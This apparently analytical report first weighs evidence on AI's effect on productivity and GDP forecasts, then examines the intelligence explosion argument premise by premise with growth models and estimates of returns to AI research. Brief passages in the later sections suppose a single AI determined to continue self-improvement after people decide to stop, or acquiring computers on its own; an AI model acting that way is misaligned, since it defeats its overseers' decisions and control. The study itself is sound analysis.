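These executives have forecast their firms' sales and employment a year ahead quite accurately, which is a reason to take their answers seriously, although working out how much of a change in sales is due to AI is harder than forecasting sales. British firms' estimate of AI's contribution has since risen from less than 0.3% in the winter survey. The Bank of England reported in November 2026 that firms on its survey panel put it at about 0.5% over three years, according to Heaton (2026), in *Half a per cent in three years*. That is still only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year.

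A survey by the investment bank Morgan Stanley found far larger gains. Companies in ten industry groups estimated that AI had raised their productivity by 8.2% to 12.3% in a year, according to Business Today's *AI could deliver double digit productivity gains*. US productivity grew by about 2% from all causes in the latest year, so gains of 8% cannot be typical of the whole economy. Respondents may have been thinking only of the departments where they had installed AI, or the survey may have attracted firms that were pleased with it. Executives also tend to overestimate gains. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which used a survey by two US regional central banks, found that measured gains lagged behind those executives perceived.

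### US productivity statistics

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*. Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* reports that it grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone, well above the 2.8% economists had forecast. However, quarterly figures are volatile and subject to revision. Statisticians have raised their first estimate of second-quarter growth from 1.4% to 2.1%.

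Growth over several years is more informative. Productivity has risen by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT was released. Federal Reserve economists conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that the improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI, and that AI's effect on national productivity is still small.

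Other economists think the gains have begun to show. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University argued in February 2026 that a productivity "liftoff" was under way after growth doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). A month later, after a large upward revision to the data, Imas also came to see signs of AI in the national figures (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

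Newer revisions weaken this case. Productivity grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*. The 2025 rate is about one and a half times the 2007–2019 average, but growth slowed both that year and in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while businesses were using more AI. This makes it hard to credit AI with the fast growth of 2024, though it doesn't rule out a gain from AI, because other influences on productivity could have hidden one.

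Individual industries offer better evidence, because AI's effects should appear first where people use it most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the US information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. The Straits Times' *AI is boosting UK productivity and harming jobs, says Bank of England* reports that software and IT consulting firms in Britain contributed 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth in 2023–2025, ten times as much as in the decade before the pandemic.

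But these industries also sell AI. An AI developer whose sales quadruple while its staff doubles raises the sector's output per worker even if no customer becomes more productive. Carollo and colleagues note that AI developers already account for a noticeable part of the US software industry's output. A rise in productivity at banks, insurers or law firms would be stronger evidence that using AI makes workers more productive.

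The national figures at least limit how large the effect can be. If AI had caused all US productivity growth above 1.5% a year since 2023, it would have raised output per hour by about 3%. The true effect is almost certainly smaller, because growth picked up before generative AI and firms report a gain only a tenth as large.

### The productivity J-curve

One explanation for the small figures is that firms have to reorganise before AI makes them more productive, and statisticians don't count most of that work as output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021, and New York Fed (2026) applies it to AI.

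Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who each settle 1,000 claims a year. For one year, it has five of them redesign the work around AI instead of settling claims. Output falls from 100,000 claims to 95,000 with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The next year all 100 are back and settle 1,080 claims each. The firm is now 8% more productive than at the start, but measured productivity rises by almost 14% from the year before. The redesign was an investment, much like buying a machine. Because the statistics left it out, they understated productivity in the first year and overstated its growth in the second.

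Electricity is the usual precedent. Factories were laid out around one large engine that drove every machine through belts, and manufacturers had to redesign them to benefit fully from electric motors. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) dates the turning point to after 1914–17, more than 30 years after the first public power stations opened.

Companies' statements to investors fit this account. Monsanto reports in *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysed nearly 500,000 earnings-call transcripts and found that about 95% of the sentences on AI and productivity concerned the future, compared with 74% of other sentences on productivity. But executives would also talk this way if the gains never came. A small effect today fits both the J-curve and a technology that does little for most firms,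 so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

If the J-curve theory is right, productivity growth should rise between 2027 and 2030, first at the firms that reorganised earliest. For a while, measured growth should overstate AI's benefit, because employees who had been redesigning the work will return to doing it. If firms that adopted AI in 2023 are still no more productive in 2028 than similar firms that did not, the J-curve will be a poor explanation. Brynjolfsson thinks this "harvest phase" has already begun. If he is right, productivity growth should soon rise clearly above the present 2.1%.

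The J-curve can also account for only a limited amount of unmeasured gain. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so for a 1% gain to go unmeasured, firms would have to be doing about $300 billion of unrecorded reorganisation a year, which is conceivable. A 5% gain would require more than $1.5 trillion a year, nearly twice what the country spends on data centres and their equipment. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Reorganisation on the larger scale is hard to reconcile with either finding.

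The J-curve gives a reason to expect larger gains later, but if AI takes even half as long as electricity did, most of them will come after 2030, too late for forecasts with that deadline. Installing software is quicker than rebuilding a factory, so AI will probably spread faster than electricity did, but nobody yet knows how much faster.

### Benefits that users do not pay for

The statistics also leave out what people gain from free or cheap chatbots. A survey method from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues put that value at $183 billion a year for US users in July 2026, or 0.5% to 0.6% of GDP. Adding it to GDP would roughly double Furman's estimate of AI's effect, although the two figures measure different things.

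If this explanation is right, the total value people place on chatbots will keep rising through 2030, but little of it will appear in GDP. That total grew by 58% between July 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, it would reach about $1.1 trillion by July 2030, or 3.5% of today's GDP. Between March and July 2026, however, it grew at a yearly rate of only about 20%, which would bring it to about $385 billion, or 1.2%. Further surveys that use the same question can show which projection is closer.

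Free benefits to consumers are not new, either. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies that found large consumer gains from online shopping and good home internet access. GDP also left out much of that benefit, so it understates today's growth more than growth in the 2000s only to the extent that chatbots add more free value each year than the earlier services did. And when someone uses a free chatbot at work, any extra output should appear in the employer's sales.

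Price statistics can also hide gains from AI. Carollo and colleagues note that software has become more expensive, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. If statisticians treat a higher price for a better product as pure inflation, they understate real output. But unmeasured gains like these do little to support the best-known forecasts, because PwC and McKinsey predicted a gain in GDP itself.

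### The growth still needed by 2030

PwC's main scenario has AI raising world GDP by 14% by 2030. The growth still needed to reach that depends on how much AI has already added. Nobody has measured this worldwide, but a rough figure is 1%. Spending on imported chips cancels out in US GDP but counts in world GDP, because the country that makes the chips includes them in its GDP. The US spending above trend comes to a little over $400 billion a year, or at most 0.4% of a world economy of well over $100 trillion. If firms everywhere have also gained the 0.3% to 0.5% that executives report, the total is a little under 1%.

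The 1% is therefore an assumption. It could be too high, because poorer countries use less AI and some of the workers and materials in data centres would otherwise have produced something else. But PwC counts all AI adopted since 2017 and the surveys cover only the past three years, so the figure could also be too low.

World GDP then has to go from 1% above the baseline to 14% above it in four years, 2027 through 2030. AI therefore has to add about three percentage points to growth every year, since 1.14 divided by 1.01 is 1.129, and the fourth root of that is 1.031. The table repeats the calculation for other starting values and for the 9.8% that PwC's model gave when adoption took ten years longer.

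| Assumed effect of AI on world GDP by 2026 | Extra growth per year to reach 14% | Extra growth per year to reach 9.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 0.5% | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 1% | 3.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 3% | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 5% | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |

The starting value has only a modest effect on the growth required. Even if AI had already added 5%, five times the assumed figure, reaching 14% would take about two extra percentage points of growth a year. PwC's baseline grows by about 3% a year, so the world economy would have to grow by about 5% a year, compared with about 6% if AI had added 1%.

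Current expectations are far lower. If productivity everywhere rises as fast as the surveyed executives expect, and GDP rises with it, AI will have added about 3% to world GDP by 2030. If the whole world matched the OECD's highest estimate for the United States, 1.3 percentage points a year, the total would be about 6%.

PwC forecast that productivity gains from AI would level off after about 2025, although it expected the gains from better products to come late. It put the productivity gains for North America at 6.7% of GDP in 2030, so most of that should be visible by now. US executives report a gain of less than 0.3% over three years. Crediting AI with all of the unusually fast growth gives 3%, which is still less than half of PwC's figure.

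The strongest argument for the forecast is that AI's effect compounds. To go from 1% to 14% in four years, the effect would have to nearly double every year, and the revenue of the leading AI developers has grown faster than that. On this path AI would add about 0.9 percentage points to world growth in 2027, 1.8 in 2028, 3.4 in 2029 and 6.3 in 2030. However, revenue can grow much faster than output when customers switch from other software or are still experimenting. Better models may not be enough to produce this growth either. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI could improve quickly at narrow tasks, such as making AI research more efficient, without improving as much at the broader range of work the economy depends on.

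Nearly four-fifths of the gain on this path would come in 2029 and 2030, so weak growth in 2027 would not refute the forecast. But by the end of 2028, world growth would have to be almost two percentage points above normal, enough to show up in ordinary GDP statistics.

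## The intelligence explosion argument, premise by premise

AI's effect on world output would have to nearly double every year to reach PwC's figure for 2030. The best-known reason to expect such fast growth is that AI could take over AI research and keep improving itself.

I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left people far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good welcomed the prospect and opened the paper by saying that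 human survival depended on building such a machine early.

### The step Good skipped

The argument has four premises:

1. Machines can match the best human AI researchers.
2. Such machines can design better machines.
3. Each improvement makes the next at least as easy.
4. Nothing else limits the process.

If anyone builds the machine that Good defined, it will be able to design a better one, because it outdoes people at everything. But an explosion also requires each improvement to be at least as easy as the last, and Good leaves out that premise when he says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

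Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more able, the successor improves on itself by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, yet ability levels off about 21% above the first machine's. If every gain were 10%, the 49th successor would be more than 100 times as able as the first machine. Cunningham and colleagues make the same criticism of Good, and add that the explosion also fails if research runs short of something that AI can't supply.

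The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He goes from AI that equals people to AI that exceeds everyone, and then to superintelligence, which is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers identified and called the proportionality thesis, is that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. More than two dozen authors wrote commentaries on the paper, and Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on this thesis.

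### Four kinds of self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" to mean several things. In a hypothetical laboratory with a fixed staff and stock of chips, human researchers double algorithmic efficiency every 12 months. The table shows what could happen once AI is used in the research.

| Term | Example | Time taken by successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI writes much of the code and people do the rest | 9, 9, 9, 9 months |
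| Full automation of AI research | AI does all the research, but good ideas soon become scarce | 1, 2, 4, 8 months |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Each doubling arrives sooner, with no extra people or chips | 12, 6, 4, 3 months |
| Mathematical singularity | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months |

Recursive self-improvement has already happened. In 2022, for example, researchers used AI to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, a calculation that AI models perform constantly. Full automation would be a much bigger change, but progress need not keep accelerating afterward. In the table, full automation causes one large jump in speed, and then progress slows down.

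The last two rows look alike, but efficiency becomes infinite in only one of them. When each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 24 months. When the doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4), the first ten take 35 months and the first hundred take 62. The total time keeps rising without limit, so efficiency never becomes infinite, although it grows faster than any exponential.

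Writers also define the terms differently. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for cases where AI capabilities become infinite in finite time. Chalmers uses "singularity" for any explosion of Good's kind, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

### The power-law model

The simplest mathematical model of the feedback is a single equation. If A is the AI's ability, then

rate of improvement = k × A^p,

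where k is a constant and p measures how strongly ability feeds back into research. If p is 1, doubling ability doubles the rate of improvement, which gives steady exponential growth. If p is below 1, ability keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, doublings come faster and faster, and the equation reaches a mathematical singularity.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

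| p | Length of the eleventh doubling | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 years | A straight line |
| 0.5 | 32 years | The square of time |
| 0.9 | 2 years | The tenth power of time |
| 1 | 1 year | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 6 months | Singularity after about 15 years |
| 2 | less than 9 hours | Singularity after 2 years |

By the eleventh doubling, ability has risen a thousandfold, but the cases p = 0.9 and p = 1.1 still differ only by a factor of four in speed. After that they diverge completely. The philosopher Toby Ord warns about this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Near the border between the two cases, a tiny difference in p changes the outcome, and all measurements of AI progress are rough.

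Economists' models of research suggest where p comes from. They make the rate of improvement proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows.

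If AI does all the research, labour is proportional to A, because an AI that needs half as much computing power can run twice as many copies on the same chips. L^λ then adds a factor of A^λ, so p becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, p is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If the two values are swapped, p is 0.8 and progress slows.

The next improvement can therefore be "at least as easy" even if it requires more work than the last one, provided the last one added enough AI labour to do the extra work in the same time. Ord also points out that A measures efficiency here, so the equation describes a growing workforce of equally clever researchers. AI could instead use the same labour to become cleverer, so the model is something of a lower bound.

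### Solomonoff's four-year singularity

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out what would happen if AI took over the job of making computers faster. Human engineers had been doubling computer speed about every two years. Suppose AI researchers now do that work and run on the computers they improve. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The total is

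2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

This is the power-law model with p equal to 2. After ten doublings, the computers are about a thousand times as fast, and a day and a half of the four years is left. After twenty, they are a million times as fast, and two minutes are left. The next doubling would have to take one minute, including designing, manufacturing and installing the new chips.

Solomonoff's example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each one took twice as much as the last, the faster researchers would only keep pace with the extra work, and every doubling would take two years. The example also assumes that thinking is the only thing that takes time. These are the two premises that critics attack most.

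The example is about speed, which Chalmers separates from intelligence because a researcher who thinks twice as fast is not necessarily more intelligent. But the two can reinforce each other. If each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence grow beyond any finite level within four years.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen. A curve that leads to infinity may still describe a process well for a long time before something stops the growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives the cautionary example of a well-known 1960 model that fitted such a curve to world population. The curve reached infinity by 2026. The actual population is about 8 billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades.

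### How long each round takes

The power-law equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI research proceeds in rounds. An AI helps to build its successor, which can contribute only once it is ready. Ord compares this with the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume steps up every tenth of a second or so, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone each time. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, which in AI research can be months or years.

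The mathematics changes a lot if improvement comes in rounds rather than continuously. In the power-law equation with p equal to 2, k equal to 1, time in years and a starting ability of 2, continuous improvement makes ability infinite after six months. If the AI instead improves by the same rule only once a year, when a new version replaces the old one, ability rises from 2 to 6 in the first year (2 plus 2 squared), then to 42, to 1,806 and to about 3.3 million. This is faster than any exponential, but ability is finite every year because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

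The length of a round may also change as AI improves. Ord proves that a singularity then occurs if and only if the lengths of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite time and ability rises without limit. Rounds of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on add up to a finite time, so adding the same small amount of ability in each round is enough for a singularity. Rounds of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length is infinite, so there is no singularity however much ability rises per round.

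The generation time also matters a great deal without any singularity. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes because 0.6% of them emerged with a delay. If all of them had emerged at once, the same multiplication would have doubled the number every tenth of a second.

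Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time of AI research can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that is only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Developing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. AI could shorten all of these, but each probably has some minimum.

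Suppose a round takes a year with human researchers, including three months of training and testing that nobody can shorten. If every round doubles ability, AI can speed up progress from one doubling a year to at most four, which is 16-fold growth a year. Growth then stays exponential at that rate until ability approaches some ceiling. If later rounds instead bring larger and larger percentage gains, ability can grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord considers this kind of growth the normal result once a model includes rounds.

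Whether a quantity becomes infinite can also depend on how researchers measure it. If an AI stops making mistakes at one kind of task, the average time between its mistakes on that task becomes infinite, but its reliability only reaches 100%, and it may still be very bad at other tasks.

So Ord's result weakens the case for a literal singularity much more than the case for a dangerous acceleration. Even if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

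### Can machines do the research?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued against the idea in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued, among other things, that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. In his view, intelligence is always specialised, and human intelligence is specialised in being human.

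Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He argued that the real world is not a random sample of all possible problems, because it contains patterns. His example is Laplace's rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give about two-thirds. If every possible sequence of tosses were equally likely, the rule would do no better than guessing. It does better when coins are biased, even if nobody knows in advance which way. Yudkowsky argued that people are more general than octopuses in the same sense, and have walked on the Moon without evolving to do so.

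Yudkowsky is right about the theorem. In any case, the argument does not require general intelligence. Chalmers showed that it works for any ability that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability, and suggested programming as a candidate. An AI good only at AI research would be enough to start the process, but the explosion might then be confined to AI research unless other abilities improved along with it.

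Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, the premise that AI may approach human intelligence, and concentrates on how fast its intelligence could grow afterwards.

### Can those machines design better ones?

Chollet also argued that civilisation, rather than any individual, designs AI, through countless people, books and computers, and that a future AI will be no more able than one person to build something greater than itself. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have proportionally exceptional achievements.

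Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it. He also thinks comparisons between people show very little, because human brains are so alike. The fact that even the cleverest chimpanzees can't build rockets wouldn't have shown that humans would never reach the Moon.

AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because Go has fixed rules and a computer can tell at once who has won, whereas a research idea may take weeks of experiments to test. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI depended on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and that progress may stall on other tasks. But the bigger problem with Chollet's objection is that a company could run thousands of copies of an AI and give them access to most of what civilisation has written down, so the AI would not have to work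 like a lone individual.

Thorstad objects more precisely that intelligence is different from the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers had cited the computer pioneer Alan Turing as evidence for the proportionality thesis, arguing that a relatively small difference between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing such machines. It is also not obvious that the difference in design ability was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything themselves. This refutes the Turing example but leaves the premise open, because researchers can test directly whether AI is getting better at AI research.

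### Does each improvement make the next at least as easy?

Chalmers expected a 10% rise in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that would make the next rise well over 10%. Thorstad objects that Chalmers offers only Turing as evidence, and Turing worked when computing was new and easy discoveries were plentiful. A single early success is weak evidence that returns will hold up through many rounds of improvement.

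In his main argument, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. Researchers have measured this slowdown in fields from drug development to computer chips. Thorstad argues that it comes from the problems themselves, not from the people working on them, so AIs doing research would face it too.

Thorstad is probably right that ideas will get harder to find, but in the power-law model this means only that β is above zero. Progress slows down only if β is also larger than λ, so that ideas get harder to find faster than better AI adds research labour. His fishing analogy leaves out this extra labour, because catching fish in it does not add more fishermen.

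On the Lex Fridman Podcast, François Chollet makes a related argument from the history of science. Science already improves itself by producing better instruments and computers, he says, yet it needs exponentially more resources to make steady progress. He cites a study in which experts rated the importance of major discoveries over more than a century, and the ratings stayed roughly flat. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this for recent history, but he blames badly run institutions and the need to teach every new scientist from scratch, whereas AI systems can copy what they know. Copying would help, and Thorstad concedes that AI is good at holding large stocks of knowledge, but copying doesn't make the remaining discoveries any easier.

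Thorstad adds that AI's performance has risen much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing has produced only steady gains in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. But Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in odds. Neither scale measures how much sooner a better AI could produce the next improvement, which is what the argument depends on.

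Yudkowsky's 2013 report describes the dispute using a number from reactor physics, k, which here is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces (a different k from the constant in the power-law equation). If k is well below 1, improvement dies out. For example, if k is one half, an initial gain of one unit leads to only two units in total. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. If k is far above 1 and each round of improvement is short, an intelligence explosion follows.

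Yudkowsky's argument for the fizzle is that many problems require exponentially more computing for each further step, so millions of copies of a brilliant scientist would achieve only a little more than one. His argument for the explosion draws on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI could. The comparison with evolution is interesting but weak. Yudkowsky himself calls this version "incredibly oversimplified", and what was easy for natural selection may be hard for engineers.

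Thorstad argues more generally that advocates have to provide the evidence because they claim so much. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Ord's mathematics partly supports Thorstad, because no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will lead to a singularity. That depends on what happens at every later level of ability. But an explosion could be worth worrying about without continuing forever, since, as Chalmers notes, the gains need only last for the limited number of rounds that lead to superintelligence. Evidence about returns over that range would therefore be useful, even if it could never prove that a singularity was coming.

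### What else could limit the process?

In the podcast, Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but argues that whenever one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. For example, an AI project that takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of experiments would still take at least 10 days if only the thinking sped up.

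Thorstad suggests chip factories, energy, and the laws of physics as possible bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues add human judgement, data, and computing power for experiments. The bottlenecks they add matter more for a software intelligence explosion, which by definition needs no new chips.

Yudkowsky accepts that progress might not speed up as much as thinking does. If AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times as fast, he could imagine progress speeding up only 50-fold. A speedup of about that size would result if 2% of the work could not go any faster, compared with 10% in Thorstad's example. Both percentages are illustrations rather than measurements, and either would allow an enormous acceleration followed by a limit.

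Yudkowsky also argues that intelligent agents find ways round bottlenecks, which is why the world economy still grows exponentially and didn't run out of wheat in 1200. This is a good reply to the claim that bottlenecks stop progress altogether. But the economy's growth also depended on ever more people and machines, and finding a way round a bottleneck can take decades. If each generation of AI has to wait for new factories, the generation time can't fall below some minimum, and by Ord's theorem there is no singularity.

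The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one AI could race ahead of everyone else, and he debated this online with Yudkowsky in late 2008. They called a sudden rise in ability "foom". Yudkowsky later summarised Hanson's view, though Hanson had not confirmed the summary. In that summary, any single AI is tiny compared with the world economy, so AI progress will depend mostly on the contributions of many firms and people, and growth will speed up gradually.

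Yudkowsky replies that an AI could rewrite its own software or obtain more computers without waiting for the rest of the economy. As evidence that large groups combine their intelligence badly, he also cites a chess game in which the world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people choosing their moves together online. But an AI developer, unlike a chess player, has to buy chips and electricity from the rest of the world, which favours Hanson. Hanson also expected fast growth. He predicted that the world economy would take between a month and a year to double, compared with more than 20 years at today's growth rates. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about how suddenly growth would speed up, and whether one AI would cause it, than about whether it could become very fast.

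Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the AI systems themselves, would choose to stop building better AI. A single AI determined to continue might be enough to restart the process, unless other AI systems kept it in check. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the government would not try to prevent such AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

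## Whether automated AI research would speed up or run down

In the power-law model, automated research speeds up if better AI adds research labour faster than ideas get harder to find. Economists have tried to measure which effect is stronger, mostly by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. Most of their central estimates are slightly above the threshold for acceleration. But these estimates come from a period when researchers had more chips every year, and with a fixed stock of chips, research could easily slow down instead.

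### Jones's equation and the returns to research

Most of the estimates rest on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

rate of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β),

where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponents reflect the two brakes on progress from the power-law model, duplicated work (λ) and ideas getting harder to find (β). If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 52% faster. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

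growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β).

If β is 0.4 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 24%.

To keep the growth rate constant, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio, called the returns to research, or r, is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in the example. Economists can estimate r while people still do the research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. If effort has long grown at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so they can use either one.

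Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises with each improvement if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. The exponent p in the simplest model also crosses 1 when λ equals β, but it is a different quantity from r. In the example, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold between speeding up and slowing down with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first there is one researcher, who doubles efficiency after two papers, or two months, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a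 half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers need just a month and a half, and later doublings are faster still. The threshold is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

The table shows what different values of r would mean if the first doubling after full automation took a month. It ignores duplicated effort.

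| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 days |
| 1 | 2 times | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 days |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 days |

Automated research can still be fast while it is slowing down. If r is 0.7, efficiency rises about 30-fold in the first ten months, which Forethought considers roughly comparable to a year of present-day progress from software and chips combined. So a value of r below 1 rules out a software intelligence explosion, but change could still be rapid for the first year or so after AI takes over the research.

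### Estimates of r

Estimates exist for several kinds of software. Forethought collected most of them from Epoch AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (a standard optimisation problem) | 1.1 | |
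| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Computer vision, Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, mostly in games | 1.6 | |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Boolean satisfiability (logic puzzles) | 3.5 | |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | |

The last figure is Forethought's own rough calculation. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Forethought divided the first rate by the second to get 4.

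Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what the efficiency figures leave out. Developers also improve models after the main training, for example by giving them tools, and new models can do things that older ones could not do at all. Each of these might double r, so their best guess was 1 to 4. The adjustments are judgements, not measurements, and without them the estimates for AI software lie much closer to 1. They also cut the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world in which the stock of chips stops growing, which is the relevant range for a software intelligence explosion. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and at 2 it takes about 30% less time.

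Ho and Whitfill doubt that this kind of data can show whether the true r is above or below 1, even though their range for language models is entirely above 1. They measured research effort by counting published papers on language processing. But language models also use ideas from other fields, such as a method of connecting layers that came from computer vision, and the count leaves out that work. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies has a similar flaw, because companies also use university research. If university research grew more slowly than company research, total effort grew more slowly than company effort, and the true r is higher than an estimate based on company data alone.

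Progress is just as hard to measure as effort. For language models, researchers lack a reliable yearly series and have only an average rate of improvement over many years, so they have to assume that the rate was steady. When Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead of by papers, effort grew by about 1.15 a year in logarithmic terms and efficiency by about 1.1. That puts r at 0.96, half of what the paper count gives for the same technology. They concluded that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further statistical analysis of old data.

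### Whether AI's help is strong enough yet

Full automation is only the limiting case. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, while people still do much of the research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Acceleration then requires

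r × (extra research effort per point) × (points gained from greater efficiency) > 1.

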